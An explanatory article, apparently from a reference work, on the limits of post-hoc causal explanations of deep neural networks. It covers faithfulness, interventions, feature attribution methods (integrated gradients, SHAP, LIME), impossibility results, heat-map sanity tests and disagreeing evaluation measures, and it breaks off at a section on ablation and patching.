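# Post-hoc causal explanations of deep neural networks and their limits

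## What would make an explanation of a network's decision true?

In machine learning, a post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output, produced by a method that played no part in computing that output. It may be a set of scores for the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, a diagram of internal steps, or a paragraph of prose. People want such explanations because nobody designs the way a neural network solves a problem. A neural network is a large mathematical function containing many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over many examples until the outputs come out right. A "deep" network is one whose function has many layers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can look up every weight, repeat any run exactly and change any number inside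 the network, yet still do not understand how it does what it does.

Researchers could once inspect small networks directly. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to 1986, when David Rumelhart and his coauthors examined each weight and activation of a network and compared what they found with their own idea of how the task should be done. The networks of the 2010s were far too big for that, so researchers turned to quicker methods, such as heat maps over the input. From about 2017, some began to experiment on the internal parts instead. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of internal parts from heat maps, which were drawing increasing doubt.

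An explanation from any of these methods can read well and still be wrong about the network. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of how the network works internally.

### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the standard picture, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, every token position has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its result back.

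Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention uses several attention heads in parallel to bring in information from the same position and earlier ones. The MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one full computation from input to prediction, and activations are the numbers the network computes during it.

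The bookkeeping is plain addition. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write each layer as:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added to it. Layers run in order, but a step-by-step explanation can mislead because the heads within a layer run at the same time, and whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later one unless something cancels it.

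In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that the output of a transformer without MLPs can be split into contributions from many separate paths. They wrote a small transformer with one attention layer as a product of three factors: the embedding, the attention layer and the final scoring step. Because the attention layer adds its output to its input, the middle factor is a sum of one term that leaves the input unchanged and one term for each head. Multiplying out the product gives a sum of paths from input to output. One path skips the attention layer and can capture only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other path runs through a single head. With more layers, a path can skip each layer or go through one of its heads, so a model with two layers of twelve heads has 13 × 13 = 169 paths. GPT-3 has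 96 layers and therefore far more paths. It also has MLPs, whose arithmetic is harder to split up, and Elhage and his coauthors reported much less success with those.

Anyone who explains an output as a chain of steps has selected one route among a great many. For example, a well-known account of how one model names the capital of the state containing Dallas goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete account of a system with so many pathways would be burdensome and even counterproductive, so an explanation has to be selective. But it goes wrong when it includes steps that the network never took.

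### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose developers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on human-written explanations. The generator will learn to produce the kind of reasons a human would give, but nothing in that training requires them to match the model's computation.

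Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model actually reached the prediction.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only rate how well the explanation fits their expectations. Measuring whether explanations help users do their job doesn't establish faithfulness either, as a counterexample from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they rely on the model more when it is right and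 perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a separate quality called utility.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think a yes-or-no verdict is unproductive, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

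### What it takes to show a cause

"The model refused because the request was dangerous" is a causal claim. According to one family of philosophical theories, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. To make such a change, called an intervention, an experimenter sets an input or an activation to a chosen value without otherwise interfering with the network, then records what happens to the output.

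*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show what each kind of evidence can establish. If a pattern of activations appears whenever a model refuses a request, that association shows only that an observer could detect refusal from the activations. Something earlier in the network might be producing both the pattern and the refusal. If researchers then overwrite the activations and the model starts to refuse, they know that changing this layer changes refusals under the conditions they tested. This does not establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against a new way of bypassing the model's safeguards.

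A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a model complied with a particular prompt, what change to its activations would have made it refuse? Researchers can test possible answers by rerunning the network with altered activations, an advantage over studying human decisions, which cannot be rerun. However, Joshi and colleagues warn that claims about interventions nobody has carried out remain largely unverifiable.

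A mediator is anything on the causal path between input and output. Mueller and colleagues treat a network's whole computation as one large causal graph in which every component can be a mediator. They measure how much a mediator matters by its indirect effect, which is the output measure with the mediator at its natural value minus the output measure on the same input after an experimenter has set the mediator to something else. They take this measure from earlier work on causal inference, citing a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland and Judea Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which formally defines the effect that runs through a mediator and the effect that does not.

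Much of the value of a causal explanation is that it can be refuted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires the test to be independent, meaning that an explanation must be checked against something it cannot shape. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to their philosophical paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and require an explanation of a network's mechanism to refer to real entities inside the model and follow an unbroken causal chain.

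### Two networks that always agree

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. For example, network A takes two numbers, x1 and x2, computes h = x1 + x2, and then computes y = 2h. Network B takes the same inputs, computes 2x1 and 2x2 along two parallel paths, and adds the results to get y. For the inputs (3, 4), A computes h = 7 and outputs 14, while B computes 6 and 8 and also outputs 14. The two networks agree on every other pair of inputs too, because 2(x1 + x2) = 2x1 + 2x2.

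The explanation "the network adds the inputs and then doubles the sum" is true of A but false of B. It implies that the network computes the sum internally and that the output depends on it. An experimenter can check this in A by leaving the inputs at (3, 4) and setting h to 10. The output becomes 20, as it should if the explanation is true, and the indirect effect is 14 − 20 = −6. B has no h to set, and the number 7 never occurs during its calculation. B does have a path carrying the value 6, but setting that to 10 gives 18, which the explanation cannot account for.

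A and B compute the same function, since 2(x1 + x2) equals 2x1 + 2x2. But they compute it differently, and this matters when someone damages or edits them. Setting h to zero in A reduces the output to 0, while setting B's first path to zero leaves an output of 8.

Mixed cases fall between A and B, and they can easily arise in large networks, which have many paths. Suppose a network computes h = x1 + x2 but then outputs h + x1 + x2, so that half of the result bypasses h. For (3, 4) the output is again 14, but setting h to 10 gives 17, whereas doubling h would give 20. The network does compute the sum and use it, but "doubles the sum" is wrong, and checking only whether changing h changes the output would miss the error. Incomplete explanations of real models raise the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues observe that an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway without establishing whether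 it is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

The choice of value also matters. Setting h to 10 is harmless in A because ordinary inputs such as (4, 6) produce that value. In a large network, an arbitrary value may push the model into a state that training never covered, and the resulting output may not reflect normal operation. For this reason, the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that an explanation's scores predict the observed effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that training covered the kinds of altered state those interventions create.

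Trained networks differ in this way too. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training runs of a single language model that differed only in their random starting point. They replaced the activations of chosen attention heads with those from a second input that calls for a different answer, and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model give that answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in one run, while the smallest set they found in another had five, even though the two models solved the task with similar accuracy (99% and 97%).

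He and colleagues also prove a stricter result about two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probability distribution at a fixed delay after the input. Setting the input and recording the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials are run, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

This is a problem for much earlier work on measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rest on an unstated premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They called this the model assumption, but did not endorse it. A method that explained A and B alike, as two steps or as two paths, would be wrong about one of them, yet under the model assumption a method fails if it explains them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore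 distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Only matching the intermediate values separates A from B, and this matching is what faithfulness means in the strict sense.

### Describing, predicting and persuading

People use explanations for at least three purposes, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. They may want to describe the computation, predict what the network will do when the input changes, or satisfy a reader. The last is the usual aim when a company has to give a customer a reason.

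Researchers can test a description with experiments inside the network, such as setting h to 10. They have not agreed on a single test, and different measures called "faithfulness" can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

Prediction is easier to check from outside the model. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output without access to the model. Researchers can also alter the input and compare the explanation with what changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) does this with models that explain their own answers. It inserts a known change into the prompt, records whether the decision flips, and checks whether the new explanation mentions the change. The paper explicitly treats the result as a proxy for the internal computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a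 model could pass every behavioural test while generating its explanation without drawing again on the cause in question.

Someone told that the toy network B adds its inputs and doubles the sum will predict its output correctly for any pair of numbers, even though the description is false. A printout of every weight in a model is a perfectly accurate description, but nobody could predict anything by reading it. Readers' ratings measure only how persuasive an explanation is, though they measure that well.

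For many purposes, prediction is enough. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would have secured a loan does not need to know whether the bank's model resembles A or B. Describing the model's mechanism becomes useful when the available tests cannot distinguish between explanations. Mueller and colleagues describe a model that refuses a user's request either because the request is toxic or because it contains a superficial correlate of toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. If every toxic request in the test set mentions such a group and no harmless one does, both explanations predict the refusals equally well. Their predictions differ when somebody asks a harmless question about that group, or when an experimenter changes the model's internal representation of one feature without changing the other.

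## What do scores for input features reveal?

The simplest question about a network's output is which parts of the input mattered. Feature attribution methods score each input feature, such as a word in a review, a pixel in an X-ray or an entry on a loan application, for its contribution to the output. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME come up most often in this literature, and they need little or no access to the network's internals. Much research since 2017 has tried to work out what the scores mean.

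### Slopes and baselines

A gradient lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. For a linear model such as f = 3x1 − 2x2, the gradient is the list of weights, (3, −2). People routinely multiply each weight in a linear model by the value of its input feature to see what that feature contributed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient of a deep network as the natural counterpart of those weights, and the product of gradient and input as a reasonable place to start. They then give an example where this product goes wrong.

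"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a network with one input feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. Scoring the feature by its gradient therefore gives it a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

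Zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know about small changes around 2. It is a poor answer for someone who wants to know why the output is 1 rather than 0. That requires a point of comparison, called the baseline. An all-black picture often serves as the baseline for images, and an embedding made of zeros for text. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

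score of input feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, the line in the example runs from 0 to 2 through the points 2α, as α goes from 0 to 1. The function's slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

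The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Here the total is 1 − 0 = 1, and the single input feature receives all of it. But if the analyst chooses a baseline of 1, the line from 1 to 2 lies entirely on the flat part of the function, and the score is 0, even though the network and the input haven't changed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the output itself, but many baselines may meet that condition.

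### Averaging over orders, and fitting a simpler model

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the members of a team. In machine learning the input features are the team. One adds the input features one at a time, notes how much the output changes as each one joins, and averages these changes over every possible order. With n input features, the score of input feature i is

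φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of input features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the input features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Most networks cannot run with part of the input missing, so v(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which defines v(S) as the model's average output given the values of the features in S. This average is hard to compute exactly, so a common shortcut fills in the missing features with values from other examples, as if the features were independent. SHAP's baseline is therefore a population of examples instead of a single point.

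Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores plus the average output add up to the output being explained. Second, absent input features receive a score of zero. Third, if a model changes so that an input feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not go down.

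Shapley values and integrated gradients each have a uniqueness proof, based on different sets of properties, so such a proof doesn't settle which method to use. The two methods can disagree even on very simple functions, such as f = min(x1, x2). With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output is 1. Shapley values average over the orders in which the features can be changed from their baseline values to their input values. In either order, the output stays at 0 until the second feature changes, so that feature gets all the credit, and the average is 1/2 for each. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), along which x1 is always the smaller of the two, so the slope with respect to x2 is zero and x1 gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

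LIME takes a different route. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes it, LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the network on each. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

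L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared difference between g and the network f over the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies that are close to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. If g is linear, its weights are the scores. In a well-known illustration from the paper that introduced LIME, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache receive positive scores, and the absence of fatigue receives a negative one.

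LIME also has a baseline, though it is easier to overlook. It is whatever the program puts in place of a deleted word or patch. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives exactly the Shapley values with one choice of weights π and no complexity penalty. LIME's original weights were rules of thumb, and with them the scores may not add up to the output.

### A correct score for an irrelevant input

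For a linear model with independent input features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Integrated gradients gives the same formula with the feature's baseline value in place of the average. Both formulas are exact, so a linear model is a good test of whether a correctly computed score can still mislead.

For example, a sensor meant to measure a quantity z might also pick up an unrelated disturbance d, so that its reading is x1 = z + d. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance, so x2 = d. The best possible model, f = x1 − x2, recovers z perfectly. When z = 1 and d = 3, the readings are x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, x1 scores +4 and x2 scores −3.

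x2 is independent of z, so a high x2 is not evidence for a low z, though a reader who sees −3 will probably conclude that it is. Variables like x2, which improve a prediction without being predictive on their own, are called suppressors. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, though, so a good model may need a patient's age to determine whether the blood pressure is unusual for that age.

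They argue that popular attribution methods cannot do what people want from them, because they give non-zero scores to suppressors. They draw on earlier proofs covering gradient methods, integrated gradients, LIME and some versions of SHAP. A doctor who sees a high score for age may reject a good model. An auditor who sees a high score for ethnicity may conclude that the model discriminates, when it might be using ethnicity to remove the influence of ethnicity from other input features. The standard tests don't catch the problem, because they delete an input feature and count a large drop in performance as a sign that its score was justified. In the example, setting x2 to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, so x2's non-zero score passes this kind of test.

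Haufe and colleagues blame the way the field develops methods, in which researchers invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, without ever defining what a correct answer would be. They suggest that, at a minimum, an important input feature should be statistically associated with the target.

One reply is that the score is true of the model, which does subtract x2. Holding x1 at 4 and raising x2 from 3 to 4 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x2 is a cause of the output by the interventionist standard. Attribution methods have no access to z, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe their aim as understanding the network's input-output behaviour, which is a property of the network rather than the data.

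The reply seems right but incomplete. The score of −3 correctly describes the model's arithmetic, and a method that gave x2 a score of zero would hide something the model does. But the score describes the effect of changing x2 alone, which could not happen outside the computer. The disturbance affects both sensors, so raising it by 1 raises x1 and x2 together and leaves the output unchanged. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a similar example, in which nobody can change x2 without also changing x1. On all the data the model will ever receive, its output is independent of x2. Justifying claims about patients or applicants from scores is a further problem, which requires knowledge of how the data came about.

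The scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose that in the training data z averages 0 and d averages 3. With these averages as the baseline, the scores for the same input are +1 for x1 and 0 for x2. On a day when d is 5, they are +3 and −2. All these scores are exact. Some methods give suppressors a score of zero in linear examples, but according to Haufe and colleagues, these methods either don't apply to non-linear models or do badly on them.

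### When a score is no better than a guess

People often use a feature's score to predict how a small change in that feature would affect the model's output. An applicant with a positive score for income expects that more income would help, and a hospital that finds a score near zero for a watermark concludes that the model ignores it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such conclusions may be no better than guesses for a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

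Using feature scores to infer how a model behaves can be treated as a statistical test. The reader sees only the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when it is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models under consideration. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Any guess that ignores the scores gives a total of 1.

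The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, then each feature gets the score it would have had if its function were the whole model. The input feature must also be able to vary around its present value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Finally, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

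Under these conditions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, whatever rule the reader uses to turn scores into conclusions.

Suppose a model has one input feature, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, and the reader cares about the range from 1.5 to 2.5. One model outputs 1 at the baseline, rises to 1.5 at x = 1.5, and then outputs x. Another outputs 1 at the baseline, rises to 2.5 at x = 1.5, and then outputs 4 − x. Both output 2 at x = 2, so completeness requires the feature to have a score of 2 − 1 = 1 in both models, even though the first model's output is rising around x = 2 and the second's is falling. The score depends on the output at the baseline, and a flexible model can take almost any value there without changing near the input. The same construction works for any score and any pair of local behaviours. Linearity extends it to models with many input features, because a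 model might depend on just one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. By the theorem, the values alone cannot justify that conclusion.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a partial theoretical answer to the objection that this is a worst case and that the networks people actually use might be better behaved. They consider a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For the baselines they consider, a quarter to a half of the time the sign of a complete and linear score at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the slope.

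They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (such as credit applications and the chemistry of wines) and three of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test examples. They varied one input feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. Then they checked how well the scores predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, all the methods were near chance. So the objection has some force for small tabular models, where the functions may be quite simple, but the experiments don't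 support it for SHAP and integrated gradients.

Some questions about a model's behaviour can still be answered despite the theorem. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change, because it measures local change. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. Anyone who can run the model can also test changes directly. For a single input feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries miss a real effect with a probability of at most (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where ε is the smallest effect that counts, δ is the size of the neighbourhood and L is the steepest slope the model can have. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of input features. For ten pixels under a watermark, in a model with a maximum slope of 1, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output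 by more than 1%, without any false alarms.

### Heat maps of a scrambled network

Well before the theorem, researchers had begun to test heat maps in cases where they knew what should happen. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. This wrecks the predictions, so a heat map that explains them should change too. Guided backpropagation, which computes something like a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed this test. Its heat maps stayed the same when the researchers randomized the last layer, which determines which class the network chooses.

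In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that the failure was much more widespread than the 2018 paper had reported. They tested methods that send a "relevance" score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using special rules instead of the ordinary gradient. They used 200 images and three image networks, the large VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and a small one. Deep Taylor decomposition, several common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation and most of the other methods in this family gave nearly the same heat map whatever the later layers contained. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map for "Persian cat" was almost indistinguishable from the one for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, was the exception.

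Sixt and colleagues compared the heat map for the correct class with the heat map for a class chosen at random, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The failing methods scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

This happens because many of the special rules pass back only positive relevance, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices pushes all starting scores towards the same direction. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If all the relevance starts on one class, (1, 0), four multiplications give (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and (41, 40). If it all starts on the other class, (0, 1), the fourth result is (40, 41). After four layers the two results are nearly proportional, and a heat map shows only proportions. DeepLIFT avoids this because it lets positive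 and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

Other researchers had noticed that some heat maps were insensitive to the class and had proposed fixes, such as subtracting the map for all other classes. Sixt and colleagues found that these fixes made the maps differ more between classes but did not prevent the underlying convergence.

The randomisation test has had problems too. Sixt and colleagues could not reproduce one of the 2018 results for guided backpropagation and traced the difference to a bug in the original code, which had kept some maps identical even when the early layers were random. The result can also depend on how one compares the maps. With certain methods, randomising the last layer only swaps positive and negative values, which a simple comparison would count as a big change. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each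 map with both the original and inverted versions and kept the higher similarity. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much a failure matters in practice. Sixt and colleagues allow that a heat map of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may be good enough if it picks out local features, because the disease affects the whole brain and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for a scoring method. Gradients and integrated gradients both pass on the sensor model f = x1 − x2, because randomising its weights changes their scores, yet x2 still gets its score of −3. Haufe and colleagues class the test among the measures that don't account for how the data were generated.

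### Planting a fault

A more demanding test is to build a network with a known fault and see whether the heat maps expose it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a signal unrelated to the task (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images for one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

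The known location of the signal determined the correct heat map for a faulty network. The comparison again used structural similarity, on which two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. The table shows how well the heat maps matched the hospital tag in each task, with the upper row for when the network relied on the tag and the lower row for when it ignored the tag.

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
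|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, ignores tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in faulty networks, but they also highlighted it in normal networks, and the difference was often small. For the dogs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network did not use the tag. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, was best at finding the tag but also gave some of the worst false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

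Those figures apply only when somebody already suspects the tag and has an image containing it. Adebayo and colleagues were more interested in faults that nobody suspects, so they also compared heat maps from faulty and normal networks on ordinary images without the tag. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The maps did differ, but an engineer inspecting a network has no normal version of it to compare with, and nothing in a map of an untagged image points to a tag.

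They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With SmoothGrad heat maps it was 3, with or without the warning, which is closer to hesitation than rejection. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user instead of pixels. All the experiments used images, so the results may not carry over to text.

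### Measures that disagree

Without a planted fault, researchers have no correct heat map to compare with, so they use general measures of faithfulness instead. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three widely used measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Infidelity tests how well the scores predict the change in output when input features are removed. It takes the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so lower is better. Sufficiency keeps only the highest-scoring input features and measures how far the output drops, so lower is also better. Comprehensiveness removes those features and measures the drop. Higher is better because removing features that matter should lower the output.

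The example has four input features, an output of 20, and three candidate explanations. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the selected features are the two that score highest in each explanation.

| Scores for the four input features | Selected | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
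|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The explanation with perfect infidelity scores worst on the other two. This is possible because the input features interact. Removing input feature 1 from the full set lowers the output by 12 points, more than removing any other feature. But input features 1 and 2 on their own produce an output of only 1, so they are far from sufficient.

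Shanklin and colleagues think the measures disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, not because one measure is simply mistaken. A list of scores could be a claim about what happens when each input feature changes, or about which input features are enough to support the output, and the list doesn't show which. They think the interpretation has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

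In one example from lending, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of other factors. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 points each to credit history and credit use. A letter that gives the top two reasons for refusing a loan would therefore name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would take off 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one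 changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

Haufe and colleagues cite work showing that when explanation methods disagree, a company that must justify a decision could pick whichever method gives the most convenient answer. They also note that developers can make a new method look faithful by choosing a favourable measure.

Retraining the model is another source of disagreement. If two input features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. A faithful ranking has to order the two features differently for the two models, while a stable ranking has to keep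 the order the same. A stable ranking therefore has to leave some pairs unranked or be wrong about some of the models.

### Scores without steps

Even if everyone agreed on the baseline, the method and the measure, the scores would not describe how the network gets from input to output.

The two toy networks from the previous section show this. One adds its inputs and doubles the sum, while the other doubles each input and adds the results. For the inputs (3, 4) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give scores of 6 and 8 in each network. These scores are correct for both networks, but they don't show that only the first network computes 7 as an intermediate value.

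Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom, implementation invariance, that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores. They reason that credit for an output belongs to the inputs, so the scores should not depend on details of construction that might vary from one training run to the next. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy the axiom, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation among those that do not. The axiom is sensible for identifying which pixels matter to the output, but scores that satisfy it cannot show which of several possible mechanisms a network uses to compute the same function. DeepLIFT's scores may depend on how a network is built, but they reveal little more about its mechanism because they are still only one number for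 each input feature.

Even a method based on a formal theory of causation has this limit if it works only on inputs. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) presents ReX, a tool that masks parts of an image to search for a small set of pixels that is enough, by itself, to produce the same classification. The explanations cover about 5% of the image on average, and 0.03% for one picture of a ladybird. They are causal claims in a strict sense, supported by real interventions, but the causal model behind them has a depth of two, in which the pixels determine the output and the entire network is a single node in between.

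The same arithmetic can assign scores between features inside a network, which is the first step in building an attribution graph. Scores for the input alone cannot show whether a model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" first identifies the state as Texas, because "Dallas" would matter just as much in a model that had memorised the answer. Distinguishing the two models requires changing something between the input and the output.

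## How do experiments inside a network test a causal chain?

Researchers change activations partway through a run and record what happens to the output, to distinguish a model that reaches "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas" from one that has memorised the answer. They can remove a component's contribution, replace it with that component's contribution from another prompt, or make that replacement along only one route through the network.

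### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

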